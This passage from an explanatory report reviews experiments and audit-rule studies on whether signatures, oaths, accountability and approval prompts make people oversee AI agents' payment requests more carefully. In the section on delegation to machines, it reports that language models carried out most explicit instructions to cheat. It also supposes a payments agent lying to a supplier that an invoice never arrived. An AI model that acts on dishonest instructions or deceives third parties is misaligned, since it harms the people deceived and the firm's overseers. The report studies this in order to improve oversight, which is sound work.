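The students in the simulator also seem to have gone wrong because they didn't check the gauges. Skitka inferred this from a follow-up on paper, in which she asked 70 students to imagine that the computer showed a fire in one engine and the gauges showed it in the other, and told them how reliable each source was. They mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer, so they did not discount the gauges when they had both readings in front of them. If so, it would help Reid to see last month's account number next to the new one, whether or not she signs. But the students with the paper task had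 nothing else to do, and other researchers have found that some people check the relevant information and follow the wrong advice anyway.

### A second person, an instruction and a warning

Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while also doing multiplication problems. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

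The pairs did not do significantly better than people flying alone. Across all crews, they missed an average of 1.85 of six events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directions (54 percent). If two people each follow 54 percent of wrong directions and catch errors independently, about 29 percent should get past both, or fewer than two in six. The simulator pairs did much worse than that. This warning applies more to two people who watch one screen together than to a second approver who receives the request separately and doesn't know whether anyone else has signed.

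The same experiment compared three briefings. The first told people that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, and the second told them that they must. The third also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and described the two kinds of error. People followed 3.84 wrong directions after the first briefing, 3.31 after the second and 2.59 after the third. Only the third made a significant difference, and it did not reduce the number of missed events. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every direction, which had no effect. A line above a signature button that reads "I confirm that I have reviewed this payment" is similar to that prompt.

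### When people expect to justify themselves

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability in simulated flights. Participants who expected to have to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong directions and performed better overall, according to Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). This is still the main evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, and RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) repeated the finding.

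Cummings leaves out that errors fell only when people were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Other forms of accountability in the same experiment did not reduce errors. A signature doesn't specify what the signer will have to answer for. If Reid's manager only asks why the payment queue is so long, Reid is accountable for speed, and the receipts with her name on them may not make her more accurate.

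*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) reports a second positive result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with the help of an automated aid that was right 60 percent of the time for some students and 80 percent for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

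This fits the reading model, in which checking is more worthwhile when errors are common. It also limits what we can infer about Reid from the result. People using an aid that is wrong two times in five are constantly reminded to check it, while Reid might go for months without such a reminder from a good payments agent. The experiment was also small, with about 13 students in each combination of aid and accountability if the groups were equal.

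### Pilots who felt accountable

Commercial pilots resemble Reid more than students do, because they use automation at work and are already accountable for what happens. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel simulator experiments with students and pilots. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly and made significantly fewer errors.

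However, the difference in that comparison appeared only when the experimenters sorted the pilots afterwards by how accountable the pilots said they felt. The experimenters had tried to make some of the pilots more accountable than others, but this manipulation did not significantly affect performance.

This correlation has several possible explanations. Feeling accountable may lead pilots to check more. Conscientious pilots may also tend both to feel accountable and to check more, without either causing the other. Or pilots who have checked their instruments carefully may say afterwards that they felt accountable because they had done so. Under the last two explanations, making careless pilots feel accountable would not lead them to check more. The comparison between pilots with and without the imposed demand tests more directly what an employer can do, and it showed no significant effect.

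That doesn't prove that imposed accountability never works on professionals. Pilots may already feel accountable every working day, so that an experimenter's demand adds little. The same may be true of Reid.

When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. If an auditor asks Reid in six months why she approved a payment, she may sincerely describe a check that she never made.

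### Feeling responsible without checking more

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) studied the question in an office task. In the experiment, 93 people, most of them psychology students, played the part of a personnel manager. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard of ratings apparently produced by AI. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could see these errors only if they clicked through from the ratings to the applicants' details.

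Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. A firm might tell its approvers something similar when it introduces signed authorizations.

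People who had read the text about responsibility agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But they had not checked more than the control group, according to software records of how long they spent on each level, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened. The people who had read the warning about errors did check more. A firm that surveyed its approvers about a new signing procedure could therefore get encouraging answers even if nobody was opening the invoices.

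People who checked more, by opening more of the detailed pages, chose better applicants, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49. This is again a correlation, but the link is easy to explain because nobody could find the errors without opening those pages.

The experiment has limits. With about 30 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between two groups, so it may have missed a modest effect of responsibility. Most participants were students with nothing at stake, and they had at most ten minutes for each job.

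Still, it agrees with Skitka's comparison of briefings. In both experiments, an obligation to check had no detectable effect, but information about how the system or its users go wrong did. A possible explanation, based on the reading model, is that a warning raises a person's estimate of the error rate and a reminder of duty doesn't. The warning's effect probably fades, though, if the agent then gets the next thousand payments right.

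Differences in the effort of checking may partly explain why accountability worked in some experiments and not in others. In the flight simulator, people could compare the aid's direction with a gauge at a glance. In the hiring task, they had to open page after page about ten applicants. If this is the reason, Reid's signature is more likely to make her compare two account numbers on one screen than search three systems for a delivery note. No experiment here varied both accountability and the effort of checking, so this explanation remains a guess.

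### An interview with nobody in the room

In earlier experiments, the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether expecting an interview works without one, as it would have to for someone who approves payments alone on her phone. Forty students ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes and could lend doctors, nurses and surgeons to a second hospital run by a computer agent. Half of them read on a slide that an expert would interview them at the end and ask them to justify their strategies. The rest were told that no data could be recorded because a hard drive had broken.

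| Average per session | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the student | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| All patients treated | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The students who expected an interview lent significantly more staff to the agent and treated significantly fewer patients themselves. So a single line on a slide changed how people behaved with nobody watching them, but the small difference in the joint total could easily be chance. They may have shared more because that would be easier to defend in an interview, much as people in Tetlock's experiments shifted their views towards those of their audience.

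The control students expected neither an interview nor any record, so recording alone might have produced part of the effect. Nobody in this task had to catch an agent's errors, so the result is better evidence about cooperation than about approval. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* describes an experiment of the same size and very similar design, in which the accountable group also shared more. It may report the same data, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

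### One option and a reject button

An approval prompt usually offers one action, which the user can approve or refuse. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a narrow choice affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

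In the first nine situations, the remaining actions included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than all the others. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about the situation. Participants with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. All groups held the system's developer responsible to about the same degree, so the one-action group did not shift responsibility to the developer.

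Reid's prompt looks like the one-action condition. If the finding carries over, a firm that shows her a single payment with "approve" and "refuse" buttons collects strong proof that she decided, while she feels that she hardly decided anything. But the loss of responsibility may be smaller in her case, because refusing a payment normally keeps the money in the bank, whereas rejecting every action could not save the drone. The drone is a better comparison when refusing achieves nothing, for instance because the agent asks again, or because the work has to go out that day and nobody else can do it.

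A second usable option was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, so the prompt could let Reid either pay the account already on file or hold the payment until the supplier confirms the change. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, which give an overseer something to click but no power over the outcome.

Cummings describes operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq who had little real choice. They had ten seconds to veto a computer's solution, and they worked with confusing displays and too little training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. She argues that interfaces can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions.

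The evidence is less clear on whether a stronger feeling of responsibility would make anyone more careful. The drone experiment could not test this, because the AI made no mistakes that a participant could have corrected. The one-action group made the best decisions in the first nine situations because the only action available was the right one. The hiring experiment gives some reason for doubt, because its participants reported feeling more responsible but did no more checking.

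### What experiments with language models add

Most tests of accountability involve simple aids that signal an event or assign a score, whereas language models also provide reasons, often good ones. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that people still follow wrong advice from such systems. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), for example, compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, over-reliance averaged 66 percent among tutors and 76 percent among crowd workers, so expertise helped only a little. Adding written reasoning increased over-reliance.

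That last result matters for protocols that let an agent attach its reason for requesting approval. A fluent note about why Marsh Timber has changed banks could make Reid less likely to ring the supplier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. This suggests that the original invoice would be a better attachment than the agent's account of it.

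Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions about which a language model was unsure. Showing them the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent. Most of the gain came from questions where the model's suggestions were right, on which accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. An approver is there to catch the model's errors, but on questions where the model was wrong, the rise of 5.3 points was not statistically significant.

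In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants who trusted chatbots accepted answers without checking them, although they had fact-checking tools. Participants also agreed with incorrect information more often when it came from a warm chatbot than when it came from a less friendly one.

Changing the display has had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also reviews a randomized experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings. But they generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the advice, and some participants became more confident after relying on it badly. A disclaimer on Reid's screen might similarly lead her to refuse more payments without getting better at spotting the fraudulent ones.

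These newer experiments vary the advice and how it is presented, so they do not show what happens when people must answer for accepting it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) comes closest to addressing this, citing earlier research that people over-rely on advice less when checking it is more worthwhile to them, which agrees with the reading model.

### An interview compared with a receipt

An experimenter who announces an interview and a firm that introduces signed receipts both tell people, before they decide, that someone may ask them about the decision. But a participant expects to be interviewed within minutes about how she went about the task, whereas Reid's receipt goes into a log, where an auditor might look at it in three years or never. In the reading model, the participant is almost certain to face a sanction, some embarrassment in front of a researcher, while Reid is unlikely to face one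 but could lose her job if she does. Multiplying the probability by the sanction might give the same result in both cases, but the experiments don't show that people respond to them equally.

A signed receipt is harder to dispute later than anyone's memory of an interview. But an interviewer asks for reasons, and a person who expects to be asked needs to have some. A receipt includes reasons only if the firm asks for them when the person signs.

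The experiments were also short. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, and a person who approves payments does so for years. Kupfer and colleagues promised participants an interview, then told them at the end that it would not take place. A false promise can work in an experiment because each participant comes only once. But Reid would learn after a few hundred receipts whether anyone ever asks about them.

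## Experiments on whether signing or naming makes people more honest

When the interview experiments worked, it was because people expected questions. The act of signing might also change conduct when people expect none. *Honesty pledges* (Peer, Mazar and colleagues, 2023) draws on research suggesting that people decide whether to cheat partly by asking whether they could still think of themselves as honest. Writing their own name might make it harder for them to cheat and keep that view of themselves. If so, Anna Reid would take more care over what she signs even if nobody ever opened the log. Researchers have mostly tested the idea by giving people a chance to cheat for small sums.

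### Typed names, PINs and handwriting

Chou's *What's in a name?* (2015) compared handwritten signatures with common electronic ones in seven studies. In the first, 58 undergraduates, each alone in a room, rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total. They received that many tickets in a raffle for $50. Before rolling, half signed a statement with a pen and half signed by typing their names on a laptop. An honest group should average about 13. *What's a Signature Worth?*, by Goedert, Nolan and Algrim, gives the averages as 12.89 for the pen group and 14.97 for the typed-name group.

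Only the second average differed significantly from 13. The groups differed by about 0.45 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but directly comparing them using the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.08. This study alone is therefore weak evidence that signing with a pen and signing with a keyboard have different effects.

Brandknew's *Is Your E-Signature Making You A Liar?* describes the other studies, which used different tasks. In one, 73 people marked their own maths tests, and invisible ink later showed who had cheated. About 18 percent of those who had signed electronically cheated, compared with 15 percent of those who had signed nothing and none of those who had signed by hand. If the three groups were equal in size, 18 percent is only four or five people. In another study, 270 people earned a raffle ticket for every head they reported in 20 virtual coin flips. People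 who had ticked a box reported 55 percent heads, those who had typed their names 54 percent and those who had used a PIN 59 percent. The share reported by people who had drawn their signatures with a mouse did not differ significantly from 50 percent.

The maths test is the most useful of these for Reid because it included people who signed nothing. Those who signed electronically seem to have been about as honest as those who didn't sign, which would mean that an electronic signature has no effect on honesty rather than reducing it.

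Chou reported one exception, a PIN that signers had chosen because it meant something to them. In a study where 312 people reported how long they had taken to read four passages, while the computer secretly timed them, 58 percent of those who signed by hand cheated. The Batten School's *Professor Chou Studies the Psychological Power of the Signature* gives 69.8 percent for those who signed with the chosen PIN and describes the difference as not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, because with about 50 people in each group, a gap of 12 percentage points could easily be chance. So could the gap of about 9 points between the chosen PIN and the worse electronic signatures.

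Chou's explanation is that a handwritten signature makes signers feel present in what they sign, and that most electronic signatures don't. When 285 people rated how much of themselves they saw in a signature, they gave handwriting about 3.4, a ticked box 2.5, a self-chosen PIN 2.3, a typed name 2.2 and a computer-generated PIN 1.8. Since the self-chosen PIN scored below the box, a feeling of presence doesn't easily explain why it would do better than the box. Another experiment supports the explanation better. Everyone signed by hand, but some first read that handwritten signatures had become weak symbols of the self, and others that they remained strong ones. In maths problems afterwards, 64 percent of the first group copied an answer that the screen appeared to flash by accident, compared with 45 percent of the second, as Brandknew reports.

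None of the seven studies tested a cryptographic key, a security device or a fingerprint. To Reid, unlocking a key with a PIN looks much like signing with a PIN, whatever mathematics follows. A fingerprint is harder to classify, because it is more personal than a typed name but people also use it to unlock their phones dozens of times a day. *Digital signatures* (Koning, Junger and van Hoof, 2020) reports two experiments on digital ways of signing in general, rather than cryptographic signatures specifically, and found no effect of any type of signature on honesty.

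### Signing first, and the retraction

Forms usually ask for a signature at the end. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed at the beginning, supposedly because this brought ethics to mind before they could cheat. Their paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which looked like greater honesty because drivers generally gain from reporting fewer miles.

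Governments took up the idea of having people sign first. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) mentions a local government that spent $15,000 and six months trying to move a signature to the top of a form. The research team, which included all five original authors, ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. The last study repeated the original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people.

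The team also published the insurance data. Before the experiment began, the customers who would sign at the top already had odometer readings about 15,000 miles lower than those of the other customers, a difference that random assignment would almost never produce in groups of that size. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated these data, and the journal PNAS retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

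The retracted claim was about where on a form the signature goes, so the retraction does not affect Lerner and Tetlock's finding about when people learn that they must explain themselves. Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. But one of their studies is relevant to Chou's result because it used her die-rolling task with 444 people, more than seven times as many as in her sample. Some reported on paper and others online, and they signed before reporting, after reporting or not at all. Every group's average was above 13 by a similar amount, so signing with a pen did not keep people honest in this study.

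### Signing compared with not signing

Some small experiments found less dishonesty when people were asked to sign something. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people claimed more than they had earned on a form with a signature at the top, compared with 9 of 23 on a form without one. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* offered future managers a truth-telling oath to sign before a game in which they could mislead another player. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 percent, which just missed the usual threshold for significance even on a one-sided test.

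Peer and colleagues ran larger experiments and registered their plans in advance. Two of the four researchers, Mazar and Ariely, also co-wrote the retracted paper. Online participants had a few seconds to find two numbers in a grid that added up to exactly 10, and earned a bonus for each grid they said they had solved. Some grids had no solution. Before starting, most participants promised to claim a solution only after checking it carefully.

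In the second experiment, 1,374 people signed or identified themselves in various ways. A comparison group who had to enter their answers solved 29 percent of the grids, while people who made no promise and only reported their score claimed 53 percent. Reading the promise and signing it with a first name or initials reduced this gap by 28 percent, and typing one's initials reduced it by 26 percent. Typing an anonymous participant number reduced it by 18 percent, which was not significant. Typed initials did about as well as a signature, contrary to what Chou's explanation would predict. But nobody read the promise without also identifying themselves or copying it out, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the signature.

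In the third experiment, which had 1,498 participants, people who only read the promise and agreed to it claimed 23 percent fewer solutions than people who made no promise. Those who also signed their names claimed 20 percent fewer, so the signature had no detectable additional effect. Typing out the promise did have a small additional effect. The kinds of promise did not differ in how much they made people fear that the researchers would punish cheating.

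Results from real forms are just as uneven. Peer and colleagues describe a US government trial in which a promise of accuracy at the top of an online form raised vendors' median reported sales by $445, which also raised the fees they owed. In Guatemala, a similar promise on a tax website had no effect. It appeared in the pop-up box that asks visitors to prove they are human, and the researchers suspected that taxpayers clicked through it to reach the form. Reid may likewise click through an approval screen that interrupts the work.

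### How the wording of an oath matters

If a signature adds little to a promise, the wording of the promise may matter more. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 honesty oaths online with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income. They paid a 35 percent "tax" to the Red Cross on the amount they reported, so they could keep more by reporting less. Those who took an oath either ticked a box or retyped the text, either before the sorting or just before they reported.

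On average, people declared 82.3 percent of their income without an oath and 86.2 percent with one. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a significant improvement of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named the exact behaviour at issue, honest reporting of "my final income from the sorting task", and reduced the share of people who under-reported from 31.3 to 18.5 percent. With an oath about earning the trust of fellow citizens, people declared 82.7 percent, hardly more than with no oath.

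The plain oath to "provide honest information in this study" came out at 85 percent, and no other oath did significantly better once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. So the advantage of specific wording is plausible but less certain than the ranking suggests. The researchers who helped choose the oaths predicted their order of success barely better than chance.

Retyping the oath worked no better overall than ticking a box, but it worked better for the most specific oath, with people declaring 92.4 percent when they retyped it and 86.9 percent when they ticked. Taking an oath just before reporting also worked slightly better than taking it earlier. Both results suggest that an approval stating what Reid has done would work better than a general undertaking in her employment contract, though Zickfeld and colleagues did not test signatures.

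Oaths can also increase dishonesty. In seven studies reported in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, oaths reduced dishonesty by a small average of 0.13 standard deviations, but in one of the studies they increased it. Peer and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who signed a declaration before an exam seem to have cheated more, perhaps because the declaration made them think cheating was common.

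### A name and a signature in an audit market

A digital signature scheme usually attaches a person's name to an action and also asks that person to sign. Blay, Gooden and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, tried to separate the effects of naming and signing in a laboratory market. The distinction mattered in practice because the US audit regulator had considered requiring lead auditors to sign their reports but settled for naming them.

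In markets of this type, students play managers, investors and auditors. A manager who wants to sell an asset must first hire an auditor to report on its value, and the auditors bid against each other for the work. An auditor who finds that the asset is worth little can say so or report a high value. A false report moves money from the investor to the manager.

Blay and colleagues compared three rules, under which auditors stayed anonymous, had their names disclosed by the market, or were named and also had to sign. Disclosure reduced false reports, and the signature reduced them further. The effects came mainly from people who had scored high on sensitivity to social norms in a questionnaire before the experiment. A signature might therefore have the least effect on people who are less sensitive to those norms, who may be the colleagues a firm is most worried about.

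The design had no group who signed without having their names disclosed, so it could not show whether a signature works alone or only strengthens the effect of a name. Gooden (2025), in *Experimental Examination of Audit Reporting Standards Data*, describes a later experiment with four conditions: neither requirement, signature only, name only, and both. It also raised the penalty for a false report from 5 to 25 cents. *Audit reporting standards data from experimental markets* (2025) makes the experiment's 1,280 reporting decisions available to other researchers. The decisions come from only 64 students (eight sessions of two markets, with four auditors in each market), or 16 per condition, so a few habitual liars in one condition could change the result.

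The 2019 experiment is the best support here for the claim that signing adds something to being named. That claim applies to Reid because the bank already knows who has logged in. But the auditors' names went to other people in the market straight away, while Reid's goes into a log that other people will probably never look at. If the effect depends on what other people will think, it should be weaker for Reid.

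### Vague instructions to a machine

All the people so far reported something themselves. A principal who uses an AI agent leaves the act to the agent, and this creates another way to stay comfortable while cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people watch ten die rolls on a screen and earn one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to report for them, through one of three interfaces. The shares of honest people were almost the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants:

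| How people reported | What counted as honest | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | All the rules matched the rolls | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | Choosing the accurate set out of three | about 50% |
| By setting a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing the accuracy end, one of seven settings | about 15% |

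The last figure somewhat exaggerates the change. A person who turned the dial at random would choose the one honest setting about 14 percent of the time, and someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, so they do not result from how honesty was defined.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by deniability. To cheat with rules, a person has to write an instruction such as "if the die shows 1, report 6", whereas with the dial she can ask for profit and leave the method to the machine. If Reid's firm were short of cash, she could tell the agent to keep as much money in the account as possible until the end of the month, and not ask how. The agent might then tell Marsh Timber that its invoice never arrived, a lie that Reid would have had to write down if she had asked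 for it explicitly.

A human assistant might also refuse to cheat. When Köbis and colleagues gave human agents written instructions to cheat fully, the agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of them, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60 percent of such instructions in a tax game and 95 percent in the die game. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance. Newer models may behave differently.

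A signed authorization could remove some of the convenient vagueness if it had to spell out what the agent may do. Reid would then see the dishonest step written out before she signed, and could not later say that the agent had thought of it. But the experiments varied only how explicit the instruction was and never asked anyone to sign it. A person can sign a vague goal as easily as a precise rule, and may prefer to if she knows that the text will be kept and that precise words would incriminate her. Reid's standing mandate is explicit about payments but does not cover what the agent may tell the suppliers. Even with explicit rules, people were less honest than when they reported in person, and about a quarter wrote rules that cheated.

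### Signing truthfully without reading

In these experiments, people who cheated usually knew the truth or could easily have known it, because they had seen the die or knew they had not found two numbers that made 10. Reid, by contrast, does not know whether the account number on the screen is right until she compares it with another. She can tap "approve" without looking and still not lie, because approving the payment makes the statement "I approve this payment" true.

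The third experiment by Peer and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether signers read what they sign. Participants agreed to a two-sentence promise. Minutes later, at the end of the experiment, the researchers showed them six quotations, three of them from the promise, and asked which ones they had seen. The share who picked more right quotations than wrong ones was 69 percent among people who had only read the promise, 64 percent among those who had read and signed it, and 95 percent among those who had copied it out.

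Copying made people attend to the text, although their better memory of it did not explain why they cheated less. A firm could borrow the method by having Reid type the last four digits of the supplier's account before she signs. Copying them from the payment request would show only that she had read the request, so she would need to take them from an earlier invoice, and the software would need to compare them with the request. The wording above the button could also help. If it read "I have compared this account number with Marsh Timber's last invoice", she would have to make a false statement to approve without checking, and any reluctance to lie would give her a reason to check. None of these experiments tried this with an approver, or tested whether the statement would still work the four-hundredth time someone saw it.

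## Named signatures in auditing and banking: what changed after they were required

Most of the experiments so far were short and had little at stake. Auditors risk their careers, and over the past two decades regulators in several countries have either required the lead auditor to sign the report personally or disclosed that auditor's name to the public. Each new rule is a natural experiment, because the same people keep doing the same work and researchers can compare the accounts from before and after.

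A company's managers write its accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them. A senior member of that firm, the engagement partner, leads the audit and is responsible for the firm's opinion on the accounts. Junior staff do most of the work, so the partner, like Anna Reid, signs for work done mostly by others. But the partner supervises the work as it happens and can send staff back to check again, whereas Reid receives a finished request.

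### How researchers measure an audit

Researchers can't directly observe the quality of an audit, so they look for signs of it in the published accounts. The most common measure uses accruals, which record money a company has earned or owes but has not yet received or paid. Accruals depend on managers' judgment, so managers can use them to distort reported profits. Researchers predict each company's accruals from those of similar companies and call the difference between the actual and predicted amounts abnormal accruals. *What's in a Name? Initial Evidence of U.S. Audit Partner Identification* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) also subtracts the abnormal accruals of the company in the same industry with the closest profitability. It ignores whether the result is positive or negative, since managers may want profits to look higher or lower.

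A second measure is the number of companies that match analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent per share, since managers just short of a target are tempted to adjust reported earnings to reach it. A third is the number of qualified opinions, in which the auditor states a reservation about the accounts.

Each measure can mislead. A fast-growing company may have unusual accruals for legitimate reasons, a company may beat the forecast by a cent without manipulating its accounts, and a nervous partner may qualify sound accounts. A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is better evidence that the auditor missed something. But in Cunningham and colleagues' data, restatements came on average 786 days after the start of the period they corrected, which is too late for a study of a rule's first year.

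### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain required audit partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013) found in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* that in the first year abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies just met an earnings threshold, and auditors issued more qualified reports. Audit fees also rose, which could mean that partners did more work or that they charged more for the risk of signing personally.

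The year 2009 was a bad one for a clean comparison. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, point out that the financial crisis and other parts of the same Companies Act could also have changed British accounts. The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect of the rule = change where the rule applied − change where it did not

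If abnormal accruals fell from 8 to 6 percent of assets in Britain and from 8 to 6.5 percent elsewhere, only half a percentage point of Britain's two-point fall would be attributed to the signature rule. Carcello and Li compared British companies with those in the United States and other European countries in this way, and the results generally still favoured the signature requirement.

*The facade of accountability* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same British rule. Compared with companies in four European markets that already required signatures, British companies manipulated their earnings more after the rule, both through accruals and through real business decisions (a company can, for instance, cut research spending to raise that year's profit). In the paper's interpretation, the signature was a ceremony that let companies look accountable while they kept manipulating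 earnings. The figures don't establish that motive, but the conflicting findings show how much the result depends on which countries researchers use to estimate what would have happened in Britain without the rule.

The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures before it introduced them under a European directive. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits after the change with earlier Dutch audits and with British audits, and detected no substantial change on several measures. Its power tests, which estimate how large an effect the data could have revealed, suggest that the study did not miss an economically important change.

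### The American rule and its comparison groups

In 2009, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), proposed that engagement partners personally sign audit reports, arguing that "the act of signing itself" would have psychological effects. Accounting firms objected, and after six years the board settled for requiring firms to name the partner on a separate form. The report still carries only the firm's signature, but since 31 January 2017 the firm has had to name the engagement partner on Form AP, which it files with the regulator up to 35 days after the report becomes public.

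Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality, higher fees and quicker reports in the rule's first year. Cunningham and colleagues began with a similar comparison of the same companies in consecutive years. They too found smaller abnormal accruals and a lower predicted chance of misstatement, but auditors seemed to issue more wrong opinions on companies' internal controls.

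They then added three comparison groups. The first was large companies that had already named their audit partner in published material from shareholder meetings. If being identifiable makes partners careful, audits should have improved less at these companies than at those whose partners were newly named. The second was companies whose audit reports were dated in the seven months before the rule began, and the third was British companies, whose partners had been signing for years.

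Most of the improvement disappeared. On eight of nine measures, the newly named partners' audits did not change significantly more than those in the two American groups, and the main measures showed no significant difference from the British group either. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their accounts somewhat faster. Fees rose by about 4 percent relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other groups. The changes Burke and colleagues had credited to the rule were probably in large part a general trend in 2017.

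A comparison group can also hide a real effect. Few people would look for a partner's name in the recording of a shareholder meeting, so those partners may not have felt publicly identified until 2017 either, and both groups could have improved together. Partners who finished an audit in December 2016 already knew that the public would learn their names the following year, so they may have become more careful too. The British companies avoid both problems but belong to a different economy. The results were similar across all three groups, which is stronger evidence than any one comparison because each group has different faults.

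The estimates were also fairly precise. For abnormal accruals, the 95 percent confidence interval in the first comparison ran from −0.019 to 0.014, which excludes Carcello and Li's estimate of −0.041 for Britain. The American rule could have had a small effect, but probably not one as large as the reported British effect.

Two later studies looked at longer periods. John and Liu (2021), in *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?*, followed American audits for up to three years after the rule. The paper's summary reports better quality, but its comparison with British companies showed no significant effect.

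Bédard and colleagues had the best comparison groups, because Canada introduced three ways of identifying partners at different times for different companies. From late 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number on the report. Later, partners who audited companies also listed in the United States were named on Form AP, and finally other Canadian reports had to carry the partner's name. Each time, the affected companies could be compared with similar Canadian companies not yet subject to the requirement. Three of the 32 results showed a significant improvement. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

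| Study | Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | UK signature | Earlier UK audits; US and European companies | Better quality, higher fees |
| *The facade of accountability* | UK signature | Four European markets with older signature rules | More earnings manipulation |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch signature | Earlier Dutch audits; UK companies | No substantial change |
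| Burke and colleagues | US naming on a form | The same companies before the rule | Better quality, higher fees |
| Cunningham and colleagues | US naming on a form | Two groups of US companies; UK companies | No significant change on most measures |
| John and Liu | US naming on a form | UK companies, up to three years | No significant change |
| Bédard and colleagues | Three Canadian formats | Canadian companies not yet covered | 3 of 32 results positive |

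*Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* (Dao and colleagues, 2019), as described by John and Liu, found better audits at American companies that named their audit partners before they had to. This is a poor test of a naming requirement, because companies that volunteered may already have had better audits. The same doubt will apply if the first firms to adopt signed authorizations for AI agents report fewer bad payments.

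### More warnings and more false alarms

Auditors add a going-concern warning to the audit report when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business. Partners can protect themselves by issuing more of these warnings, just as Reid can by refusing unfamiliar payments. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022) found that American auditors issued more warnings after the naming rule, and that more of them were false alarms. A false alarm can hasten a company's bankruptcy, because banks may refuse to lend to the company.

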